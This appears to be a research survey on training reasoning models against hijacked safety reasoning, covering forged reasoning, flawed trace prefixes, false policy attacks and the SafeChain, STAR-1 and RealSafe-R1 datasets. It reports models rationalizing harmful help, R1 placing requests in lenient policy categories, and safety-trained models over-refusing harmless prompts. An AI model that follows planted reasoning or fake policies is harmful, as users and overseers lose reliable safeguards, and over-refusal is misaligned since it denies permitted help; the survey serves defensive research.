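# Training reasoning models to resist hijacked safety reasoning

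## How safety reasoning can be hijacked and where training can intervene

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Developers first valued the trace for mathematics and programming. Since late 2024 they have also used it for safety, by having the model work through a safety policy (written rules on which requests to answer, limit or refuse) before it answers. This deliberation can catch disguised or borderline requests that the model would misjudge if it decided instantly, but it also gives attackers a new target. In hijacked safety reasoning, inserted or misleading text steers the deliberation to a conclusion that the model's real policy would not support, and the model helps with something it should have refused.

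### From prompt to trace to answer

*Self-ReSET* (2026), which presents a method for training models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning, writes the process as two draws. Given a prompt *x*, the model draws a trace *z*. Given *x* and *z* together, it draws an answer *y*:

*z* ~ π(· | *x*)

*y* ~ π(· | *x*, *z*)

Here π stands for the probabilities over text that the model has learned. It generates both parts one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token depends on everything before it. The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over all the traces that might precede it:

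P(*y* | *x*) = Σ π(*z* | *x*) · π(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over *z*

The second factor does not depend on who wrote *z*. If someone places a prefix *z*₀ at the start of the trace, the model writes a continuation *z*₁, and the answer then comes from π(*y* | *x*, *z*₀, *z*₁). Even if the model would almost never have written *z*₀ unaided, that small probability no longer enters the calculation. Text inserted in the prompt works less directly, by changing *x* to some *x*′, which shifts both the traces the model tends to write and the answers it gives after them. *RAPO* (2026), another training proposal, also treats the trace as ordinary context, so a written judgment that something is harmful affects what the model writes next. A mistaken judgment affects it in the same way.

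In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace in four open models. For each of about 2,400 prompts, they drew five traces and then five answers from each trace, and scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific help. With only the prompt fixed, the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an average standard deviation of 0.212. Fixing the trace as well reduced it to 0.108. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003. Some of this drop occurs because five answers usually vary less than twenty-five, so individual prompts are better evidence. For one prompt, the Llama model generated five traces, and ten answers were drawn from each. Two of the traces led to full compliance every time, and the other three led to refusal every time.

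In that model, the opening sentence of the trace could determine the outcome. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning produced average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over fifteen runs each. The outcome developed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which is larger and also had explicit safety training, so the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

The safety of a trace also predicts the safety of the answer. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined responses from DeepSeek's R1 family to a standard set of harmful prompts. When the trace was unsafe, 61% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 4% when the trace was safe. These figures do not prove that unsafe traces cause unsafe answers, since a more provocative request might produce both. But safety also improved when the researchers forced the models to skip the trace. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*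 (2026) reports a similar pattern in three small R1 models, whose safety deteriorated only when the trace was switched on. Reasoning can therefore make a model with little safety training less safe.

### Deliberative alignment

Nearly every method for repairing this weakness uses supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs token by token, while reinforcement learning has the model generate its own outputs and updates it toward those that score higher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produced sixteen outputs for each question. Each output's weight in the update was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For the first version, R1-Zero, the reward depended only on the correctness of the final answer and the layout of the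 response, so it placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek then made smaller models by supervised fine-tuning on roughly 800,000 of R1's outputs, a process known as distillation. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for these distilled models, which are now common test subjects in research on safe reasoning.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the practice of training a model to reason over the text of a safety policy. The company began with a reasoning model that had learned to be helpful and had seen no safety data. It then proceeded as follows:

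1. It put the policy text relevant to each category of request into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and had the model respond to safety-related prompts. The resulting traces cited and applied the policy.
2. A second model with access to the policy scored these responses, and OpenAI kept the good ones.
3. OpenAI deleted the policy text from the examples, leaving only the request, the trace and the answer, and fine-tuned the model on them.
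4. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards from the same policy-aware scoring model.

Because of the deletion in step 3, the model must learn to recall the rules and apply them habitually. Earlier approaches, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, used written standards only to label or rank training examples, so the trained model had to infer the rules from the labels. In the reinforcement learning stage, the scoring model reads the request and the final answer but not the trace. BlueDot's *Deliberative alignment* explains that this avoids rewarding reasoning that merely looks good.

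OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, resisted attacks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. In *On deliberative alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the results but pointed out that the tests used attacks designed against models without such training, and that new attacks aimed at the chain of thought were to be expected.

### Four ways the deliberation goes wrong

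In February 2025, *H-CoT* (Kuo et al.) named the problem "hijacking the chain of thought" and showed that prompts could turn a model's own safety reasoning toward harmful output.

Forged reasoning is text by another author, human or machine, that imitates the model's own deliberation. It arrives in a user message or in tool output, such as a retrieved web page, so it is part of *x* in the notation above, and an attacker needs no special access to plant it. Role labels, which mark text as coming from the system, user, tool or model, should identify the forgery as foreign, but they do not always suffice. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite work in which models treated planted reasoning as their own and continued from it.

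A flawed prefix sits in *z* itself, where the model's own reasoning belongs. Placing one there takes more control, but many open models and some commercial interfaces allow it. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe model in a family and had the other models continue from them. The 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses fell from 72% to 35%. When the weakest model continued from the strongest model's reasoning, its share of safe responses rose from 14% to 51%. Prefixes that leaned toward refusal also made models turn down harmless requests.

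In a false policy attack, a user writes rules and presents them as the ones in force. Models trained with deliberative alignment are particularly exposed because they learn to find the relevant rules and apply them, but the real rules normally aren't in the input and have to be recalled. The model can therefore apply a convincing imitation from the user's message instead of the real policy. Its reasoning may then be valid at every step and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the premise is false. Training a model to reason more carefully may not help with this, so it has to learn that a user cannot set the policy.

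The remaining failure occurs without an attacker. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models that had received further training on harmless mathematics or programming problems. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests before that training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. In a substantial share of these cases, the trace contained a rationalization that nobody had suggested, such as an assumption that the user was a security professional or that the question was hypothetical. In more than 85% of the traces with such a rationalization, the model had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, so ignorance does not explain the failure. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training largely corrected the behavior, which suggests that the model still had the relevant knowledge but the further training had reduced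 its effect on the answer.

### Where each training method acts

The two-step notation also separates the defenses, since each of them changes a different part of the process.

| Training method | What it changes | Failure it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on safe reasoning traces | Which traces the model tends to write for a given prompt | The model's own rationalizations |
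| Fine-tuning on flawed reasoning followed by a correction | What the model writes after a bad passage | Flawed prefixes and the model's own rationalizations |
| Reinforcement learning from unsafe starting points | Which continuations of a bad opening earn a reward | Flawed prefixes |
| Instruction-hierarchy training, which ranks the sources of instructions | How much authority user and tool text carries | False policy text and forged reasoning |
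| Training for the same behavior with and without tampering | How far inserted text can move the answer | Forged reasoning and other insertions present in training |

The safe traces for the method in the first row usually come from a stronger model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes SafeChain and STAR-1 as datasets of this kind, and proposes instead that the model being trained write its own examples. The RealSafe-R1 models are distilled R1 models fine-tuned on about 15,000 safe traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Whatever their source, such examples show good reasoning from start to finish, so a model trained on them gets little practice at abandoning bad reasoning.

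Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar gap, according to Peng and colleagues. It rewards the final response to a reasoning trace that the model itself began, so training rarely includes openings that the model is unlikely to write, and an attacker can choose exactly those. Peng and colleagues therefore insert flawed openings during training and reward the model for recovering. *Self-ReSET* also trains recovery, but it starts from unsafe reasoning that the model has produced itself. This reasoning is on-policy, meaning that it comes from the current version of the model in training. It matches the mistakes the model really makes, but not necessarily those an attacker would write for it.

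Neither kind of recovery training teaches the model whose rules to follow. A model could learn to correct every unsafe opening and still accept a fake policy, because reasoning that follows that policy would not look like a mistake. Conversely, a model that gives user text no authority may still continue a bad prefix, because the prefix is labeled as the model's own reasoning.

### How researchers score the results

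The usual measure of a defense is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that end in an unsafe response. Researchers often count requests instead, and mark a request as a success for the attacker if any of several attempts works, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

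The definition of "unsafe" can matter even more. One simple method searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, this method gave an attack success rate of 96.0%. A language model applying stricter criteria classified only 2.7% as successful. Many of the supposed successes were useless. In a sample of 50 from one model, 31 just translated the request back into English.

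The stricter criteria came from StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built to address this problem. It contains 313 harmful prompts in six categories, and an evaluator that scores each response as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague or incoherent answer thus scores about as low as a refusal. Against human ratings of 1,361 responses, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the StrongREJECT evaluator by 0.01. Many researchers borrow the prompts without the evaluator, however. Yong and Bach used a judge with a five-point scale and a cutoff, while Peng and colleagues reported the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged safe. Two scores "on StrongREJECT" may therefore measure different things.

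StrongREJECT uses openly harmful prompts. WildJailbreak, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), also includes disguised requests modeled on tactics real users have tried. Its 262,000 training examples cover four types of prompt: plain harmful, plain harmless, adversarial harmful and adversarial harmless. An adversarial harmless prompt looks like an attack but contains no dangerous request. The test set has 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts and 250 adversarial harmless ones.

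The harmless prompts test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) focuses on this problem, using 250 safe prompts that are worded like unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

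An attack success rate does not measure this kind of error, because it counts every refusal as safe. A model that refused everything would have a perfect score of 0% and would be, as Röttger and colleagues put it, "completely useless." *WildTeaming at Scale* shows that training can move a model in that direction. A model trained on all four types of prompt had an attack success rate of 1.7% and refused 1.6% of adversarial harmless requests. Leaving the harmless examples out of training lowered the attack success rate to 0.2% but raised the refusal rate on those harmless requests to 54.4%.

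A model can also refuse often and still be unsafe. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Refusals of benign questions about ethics rose from 0.5% to 83%, while toxicity on a separate test more than doubled. Models with dedicated safety training can show both problems too. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a distilled R1 model on harmful goals that the model had to piece together from scattered fragments. The version trained on STAR-1 still gave unsafe responses in 45% of cases, and the version trained with SafePath did so in 18%. The original model refused 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the STAR-1 version refused 36.4% and the SafePath version 41.2%.

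## How SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 teach safe reasoning

The simplest way to make a model reason more safely is to train it to imitate traces of good reasoning. Three groups did this for the distilled R1 models. *SafeChain* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) built a set of 40,000 examples. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,000, selected from a pool more than 500 times as large. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained on 15,000 refusals.

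*AdvChain* (2025), a later training proposal, sets out the format that such datasets share. Each example joins a harmful prompt *x*, a safe trace *z* that identifies the risk, and a safe answer *y*, usually a refusal. SafeChain also includes harmless prompts. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to minimize

L = −Σ [log π(*z* | *x*) + log π(*y* | *x*, *z*)], summed over the training examples

The first term makes the safe trace more probable given its prompt, and the second makes the safe answer more probable after that trace. Neither term covers what the model should do after a flawed opening *z*₀ written by someone else.

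The three datasets differ mainly in how the researchers obtained the traces and which ones they kept.

| | SafeChain | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | WildJailbreak | 18 public datasets | PKU-SafeRLHF and JailbreakV-28k |
| Model that wrote the traces | R1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Guidance for that model | None described | A policy for the request's category | An instruction to refuse clear risks |
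| Condition for keeping an example | All five responses to the prompt are safe | Top marks on three criteria, then balancing | The answer is an explicit refusal |
| Examples | 40,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Harmless prompts among them | 22,112 | None | None |
| Passes through the data in training | 2 | 5 | 1 |

### SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues drew 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak, 12,500 from each of its four types. R1-70B, the largest of the distilled R1 models, wrote five responses to every instruction. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the responses, and the researchers kept an instruction only if all five were safe. They then picked one of the five responses to each remaining instruction at random as the training example.

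The all-five rule mainly selects easy prompts. *ThinkSafe* points out that if a model responds safely to a prompt with probability α on each attempt, the prompt is kept with probability α⁵. A prompt that R1-70B handles safely nine times in ten has a 59% chance of being kept, while one it handles safely half the time has a 3% chance. The filter therefore tends to remove the prompts most likely to make the teacher reason unsafely, even though good traces for them would be especially useful. R1-70B was also not a very safe teacher, responding safely to 55.3% of StrongREJECT's prompts in Jiang and colleagues' own tests.

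Fine-tuning raised R1-7B's share of safe responses from 36.4% to 53.4% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 61.2% on WildJailbreak. R1-8B improved by similar amounts, to 62.3% and 62.8%. More than a third of both models' responses remained unsafe on each test, even though the evaluation favored the fine-tuned models in one respect. Llama-Guard had selected the training data and also scored the results, so any blind spot in the classifier would affect both. In a separate check, Llama-Guard agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses.

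For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired the same 40,000 instructions with safe answers from GPT-3.5 that had no reasoning traces. Training on these short answers made R1-7B much safer, at 95.2% on StrongREJECT and 96.8% on WildJailbreak. But it also cut the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.3% to 14.5%, while the version trained on SafeChain scored 39.6%. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

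This is good evidence that safety training should keep the trace if the model is to go on solving hard problems. The reason for the difference in safety is less clear, because the two datasets differ both in who wrote the answers and in whether a trace precedes them. Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher safety to GPT-3.5's strict moderation. But much of the gain from the short answers may come from teaching the model to stop reasoning, because the original R1-7B responded safely to 99.7% of StrongREJECT's prompts when they forced it to skip its trace, without further training.

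Some of the other changes also have little to do with safe reasoning. R1-7B's score on HumanEval, a simpler programming test, rose from 39.0% to 63.4% with SafeChain, but it rose almost as much, to 62.2%, with the GPT-3.5 answers. R1-8B improved from 16.7% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions in this version, so it gained eight questions, while R1-7B answered two fewer correctly.

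### STAR-1

Wang and colleagues thought that a few excellent examples could do more than many ordinary ones. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 datasets and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. They also removed instructions that closely resembled their test questions. But about half of the original pool came from WildJailbreak, which was also one of their four safety tests, so the trained models may have already seen its styles of attack.

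Wang and colleagues next defined eight safety categories, including privacy, self-harm and criminal behavior, and wrote a short policy for each, drawing on rules published by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy states its objective and lists when to refuse, give a limited or educational answer, or point the user to help. GPT-4o assigned each instruction to one or more categories. The researchers excluded instructions that fit no category, such as those on politically disputed topics that countries treat differently, because they wanted only requests that nearly everyone would call harmful.

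DeepSeek-R1 then received each instruction with the matching policy. It was prompted to check its proposed answer against the policy, cite the relevant passages, and treat the policy as part of its own memory rather than something the user had supplied. The training example contains the instruction, the trace and the answer, but not the policy. In one published example, the trace cites the first section of the harassment policy. A model trained on this example has to write that citation without seeing the section, so it must learn the rule itself, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

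This habit could leave the model open to false policy attacks. Wang and colleagues describe no examples designed to teach it to ignore a competing policy in the user's message.

GPT-4o scored every trace and answer from 0 to 10 on three criteria: safety, use of the relevant rules, and soundness of the reasoning. Only 2,368 examples, about 6%, received a 10 on all three. To keep a few large datasets and common categories from dominating, Wang and colleagues then gave each remaining example *x* a discard value:

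P_discard(*x*) = p_s(*x*) · p_c(*x*) if p_s(*x*) ≥ p̄_s and p_c(*x*) ≥ p̄_c; otherwise 0

Here p_s(*x*) is the share of the current examples that come from the same source as *x*, p_c(*x*) is the share in the same category, and the bars mark the average shares. Suppose that 2,000 examples remain, of which 600 come from one large source and 500 concern crime. A crime example from the large source has a P_discard value of 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, while one from a source with 200 examples has a value of 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. An example from the large source in a category with only 100 members has a value of 0, because its category's share of 0.05 is below the average of 0.125 for eight categories. The researchers used P_discard to rank examples rather than as a probability, repeatedly removing the one with the highest value until 1,000 were left.

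Because the dataset is so small, five passes over it took only 40 updates, or 45 minutes on eight GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model. Average safety across the four tests rose from 45.4% to 93.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Average scores on five reasoning and knowledge tests fell from 60.4% to 57.4% for the smaller of these two models and rose from 74.8% to 76.1% for the larger.

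Wang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on SafeChain. Average safety was 67.1% with a random sample of 1,000 SafeChain examples and only 70.6% with all 40,000. They credit STAR-1's advantage to its policy-based reasoning and its filtering, but STAR-1 also had a much larger teacher model and contained no harmless prompts, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. A cleaner comparison used 1,000 examples from STAR-1's own pool with an average score of 7.7. These gave 83.9%, about nine points less than the examples with perfect scores, which suggests that the filtering matters.

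Another experiment removed the traces from STAR-1 and kept the answers. Average safety reached only 79.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 54.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, compared with 93.3% and 90.3% with the full examples. The result was reversed, or nearly so, for ordinary chat models that do not write traces. For example, Llama 3.1 8B reached 97.7% with answers alone and 91.4% with the traces included.

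The drop in the reasoning models seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues' experiment, in which answers without traces worked best for safety. The amount of training may explain the difference. Forty thousand short answers to harmful and harmless requests could teach a model to stop writing traces. After 40 updates on refusals alone, a model may still write a trace, and nothing in the training would have made that trace safer. Neither group tested this explanation. *ThinkSafe* also found that removing the reasoning from refusals made R1-7B and R1-8B less safe, but made Alibaba's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model slightly safer.

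Because STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, models trained on it refused many harmless ones on XSTest. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite STAR-1's requests as harmless ones with similar wording. For example, a question about breaking into a house might become one about a locked spreadsheet. DeepSeek-R1 answered the new requests, and 915 examples passed a quality filter. The researchers scored a full answer as 1 and a partial refusal as 0.5. Adding the new examples raised the two models' average score on XSTest's safe prompts from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered their average safety from 94.0% to 90.3%.

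### RealSafe-R1 and reasoning around a policy

Zhang and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often identified a risk in its trace and then helped anyway. They concluded that the model could recognize harm but lacked a clear specification of how to respond. Deliberative alignment would supply one through written policies. But when the researchers gave R1 such policies, it sometimes reasoned at length to avoid the stricter rules, and justified answering an unsafe request by placing it in a less restrictive category.

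They do not report how often this happened. Even as an informal observation, it is relevant to hijacked safety reasoning because the model used a genuine policy to justify the wrong answer, without anyone tampering with its input. The model went wrong in deciding which rule applied, whereas a false policy attack exploits its tendency to follow rules. A model could therefore learn never to accept a policy from a user and still misapply the real one.

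Wang and colleagues also showed policies to R1 and obtained good training data. Their procedure limited the problem in two ways. GPT-4o chose the category before R1 began to reason, so R1 had less freedom to pick a lenient one, and GPT-4o's scoring later removed 94% of the output. That percentage shows how heavily the data was checked to produce the final 1,000 traces, but it doesn't measure how often R1 evaded a policy, since an example could also lose points for citing an irrelevant rule or skipping a step.

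Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by selecting only prompts with plainly unacceptable aims, 10,000 direct requests and 5,000 disguised as jailbreaks. In place of the policies, they gave R1 a short instruction to look for illegal or unethical risks while thinking, refuse clearly if they were very apparent, and otherwise do what the user asked. They then deleted every response without an explicit refusal. R1 therefore didn't have to reason about policy categories, but the training data had no examples of it considering a risk and correctly deciding to help.

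The trained models resisted attacks much better. Zhang and colleagues measured this on StrongREJECT's scale of 0 to 1, where lower scores are safer. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.25 to 0.00 on unaltered harmful prompts. The score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under PAIR, an automated attack in which another model keeps revising the prompt, and from 0.61 to 0.10 under an attack that uses misrepresentation to persuade the model.

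After training, the models fully answered fewer of the safe prompts in XSTest. The share fell from 94.0% to 79.2% at 32 billion parameters, and from 90.0% to 9.6% at 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues call the increase in refusals "slight", which is hard to reconcile with the figures for the smaller models. The table gives the percentage of XSTest prompts that each model refused outright, before and after training.

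| Parameters | Safe prompts, before | Safe prompts, after | Unsafe prompts, before | Unsafe prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18.0 | 72.0 | 35.5 | 85.5 |
| 7 billion | 8.4 | 88.8 | 35.5 | 98.0 |
| 8 billion | 6.8 | 35.6 | 24.5 | 87.0 |
| 14 billion | 4.8 | 23.6 | 24.5 | 87.0 |
| 32 billion | 4.8 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 81.0 |

At 32 billion parameters, the gap between the refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts grew from about 22 to 62 points, so the model became much better at telling the two apart. At 7 billion, the gap shrank from about 27 to 9 points. That model had mostly learned to refuse, so its low PAIR score of 0.11 is weak evidence of better reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the lack of harmless training data caused the over-refusal.

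The comparison with SafeChain, whose data are more than half harmless, fits that explanation. At 8 billion parameters, the SafeChain model fully answered 97.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 90.8% for the original model and 56.8% for the RealSafe-R1 model. But the SafeChain model refused 25.0% of the unsafe prompts, barely more than the original's 24.5%. Under PAIR, it scored 0.68, close to the original's 0.71.

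Zhang and colleagues also report that the models kept their general abilities. The 32-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks rose from 69.65 to 70.32. The increase came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the score rose by more than seven points. The average on the other four, which test mathematics, science and programming, fell by about one point, a small loss compared with the large gain in safety at this size.

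### The original tests changed only the prompt

All three evaluations changed only the prompt *x* and left the model to write the whole reasoning trace *z*. They used openly harmful requests, jailbreak prompts from existing collections and, for RealSafe-R1, prompts altered by automated attacks. In other experiments, SafeChain forced the trace to be empty, very short or very long. It did this to make the original models safer, not to attack the models trained on its dataset.

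The reported gains thus apply to traces the model begins itself. They support the claim that training changes π(*z* | *x*) so that the model is more likely to start and finish a safe trace, even when the prompt is disguised. They do not show how the model behaves when the trace already has a flawed opening, a question other researchers studied later.

### Retests in 2026

SafeChain and STAR-1 have become standard baselines for new methods, and *First Token Matters* (2026) still used both in September 2026. These repeated tests show how much the results depend on training details. The next table gives R1-7B's percentage of safe responses on StrongREJECT in four studies. Where a study reports the percentage of unsafe responses, the figure is 100 minus that number.

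| Study | How the trained models were obtained | Original model | After SafeChain | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Original training | 36.4 | 53.4 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | New training on each dataset | 36.1 | 64.9 | 99.0 |
| *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* | Published SafeChain model | 34.0 | 54.8 | – |
| *ThinkSafe* | New training with LoRA | 36.4 | 45.4 | 52.1 |

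The four studies report nearly the same results for the original model, and the two that used Jiang and colleagues' trained model also agree on its results. The large differences arise when researchers repeat the training. *ThinkSafe* used LoRA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, while Wang and colleagues updated all the weights. This is the most likely reason STAR-1 brought the same model to 99.0% in one study and 52.1% in the other. The training method does not affect every model equally, since STAR-1 with LoRA still brought R1-8B to about 96%. A dataset's reported effect therefore also depends on the model and the training method.

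SafeChain can make newer models less safe. In *ThinkSafe*, it raised the share of harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 8.31% to 41.21% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 4.47% to 38.95% for the 8-billion-parameter one. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* used a different judge and found a rise from 26.0% to 51.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Both studies found that SafeChain modestly improved that model's results on WildJailbreak. One plausible explanation is that Qwen3 was already better than SafeChain's teacher, R1-70B, at refusing plainly harmful requests, so learning to imitate R1-70B brought it closer to that model's level.

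SafeChain models are also vulnerable in longer conversations. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) attacked them over several turns and recorded whether each model gave a harmful response on each of ten datasets. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models did so on two datasets, the 14-billion-parameter model on four and the 32-billion-parameter model on five. These counts are rough because each dataset has only one yes-or-no result, but they don't suggest that a larger model makes up for the limits of the training data.

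UnsafeChain, a 2025 dataset by Raj Vardhan Tomar, Preslav Nakov and Yuxia Wang, concentrates on hard prompts, which SafeChain's filter tends to remove. In the one available comparison on R1-7B, from the study that used the published SafeChain model, UnsafeChain reduced the attack success rate less than SafeChain did. On StrongREJECT, the rate fell from 66.0% for the original model to 51.8% with UnsafeChain and to 45.2% with SafeChain. On WildJailbreak, it fell from 64.4% to 62.0% with UnsafeChain and to 48.0% with SafeChain.

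### Extensions of the datasets

Some researchers now add the harmless examples by default. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) uses STAR-1 combined with its harmless companion set as a baseline, about 2,000 examples in total, and doubles the number of passes through the data.

*ThinkSafe* keeps SafeChain's prompts but has the model in training write its own traces instead of using a teacher's. The researchers add a sentence before each harmful prompt stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse, and they leave harmless prompts unchanged. Llama-Guard removes unsafe responses, and the model then trains on the rest.

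The argument for this approach starts from the model's original distribution over responses, *p*. Let α be the probability that a response from *p* passes the safety filter, and let *p*⁺ be the same distribution restricted to responses that pass. For any training target *r* made up only of passing responses,

KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term on the right is the distance the model must move to give up unsafe responses. The second is zero only if *r* equals *p*⁺, so a teacher that reasons in another style adds to that distance. Moving less should help preserve the model's other abilities, although *ThinkSafe* acknowledges that a small distance does not guarantee good results. The added sentence also shifts the traces somewhat away from *p*⁺.

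A measurement on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supports the idea. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it would be choosing among at each step, was 1.55 on its own safety traces and 7.35 on STAR-1's. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on SafeChain's traces increased harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 8.31% to 41.21%, while training on self-written traces for the same prompts reduced them to 0.32%. The difference must therefore come from the traces, their filtering or the training settings.

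Self-written traces need the extra sentence to work. When *ThinkSafe* left it out and applied SafeChain's all-five rule to responses from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the combined rate of harmful responses and over-refusals was 21.3%, up slightly from 19.6% before training. With the sentence, the rate fell to 4.5%. A teacher can still be the better choice. On R1-8B, STAR-1 had a combined rate of 13.6%, compared with 19.1% for self-written traces, although the self-written traces preserved more of the model's reasoning ability.

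*STAR-S* (2026) applies the same principle to reasoning about explicit rules. Starting from 5,000 WildJailbreak examples, it has a 14-billion-parameter model reason over a set of safety rules, trains the model on the resulting traces, and then uses the improved model to generate new traces for the next round. This keeps the traces close to how the model currently reasons, unlike a fixed set from a teacher.

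In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) divided reasoning traces into segments and found that self-questioning, such as checking whether a request violates the model's policies, was common before safe answers and almost absent before unsafe ones. They then automatically inserted such questions where the model was nearly certain of its next token, a sign that it had committed to a line of reasoning. Without any training, this raised R1-7B's share of safe responses on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 45.0% to 90.5%, compared with 70.0% for SafeChain.

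Kim and colleagues attribute SafeChain's smaller gain to its fixed training data. Their own method adds a question to *z* that, like a flawed prefix, the model did not generate itself. The question can come after the reasoning has already gone wrong, which gives the model a chance to correct it.

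## Fine-tuning on reasoning that goes wrong and is corrected

Training can also teach a model to write such corrections itself. *AdvChain*, released in September 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, does this with supervised fine-tuning. The flawless traces in datasets such as STAR-1 and SafeChain give a model no practice at correcting errors, so *AdvChain* adds mistakes to the training traces and follows each one with a correction.

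### The snowball effect

*AdvChain* calls it a "snowball effect" when a small error in one reasoning step makes the following steps worse, until the model helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. To look for this effect, the researchers gave harmful prompts from WildJailbreak to R1-7B and to a version of that model trained on STAR-1. They split each trace into steps at its blank lines and had GPT-4o rate every step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). They kept only the traces whose first steps scored 2 or lower and whose final answer Llama-Guard judged harmful. In these traces, the average score started below 1.5 and often exceeded 4 in the last steps.

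A matching analysis covered harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the models had refused. GPT-4o rated helpfulness, and the researchers kept traces that started with a score of at least 4. Average helpfulness began above 4.5 and often fell below 2 in the second half of the trace.

Much of this result follows from the selection rule. If a trace has to begin safely and lead to a harmful answer, its harm score will almost always rise somewhere. The analysis doesn't give the share of unsafe answers that arise this way. A rising average also doesn't prove that harm builds up gradually, because traces that switch abruptly at different points can average out to a smooth slope too. The original R1-7B, which has no documented safety training, follows the same pattern as the STAR-1 version, so imitating flawless safety traces cannot be the cause, although it may fail to remove the pattern.

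Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, offer better evidence of how common the problem is, because they selected traces only for ending in an unsafe answer, regardless of how they began. They ran several reasoning models on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and had another model check whether each trace had recognized the risk. The trace had done so in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1.

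Mao and colleagues also sorted these cases by how the model overrode its own judgment. In 57% to 59% of them, depending on the model, it treated a harmful answer as acceptable if it came with a warning. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent. The second group fits the description of reasoning that drifts. In the first group, the model still identifies the request as dangerous but applies the wrong rule about what to do, which is closer to a misunderstanding of the policy than to a small error that grows.

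It is also unclear whether a model needs to see mistakes in training to stop making them. Yong and Bach largely corrected self-jailbreaking with safety examples from STAR-1, which are flawless traces of the kind that *AdvChain* considers inadequate. But they let the model write its whole trace. *AdvChain*'s argument is stronger when someone else has already misdirected the trace.

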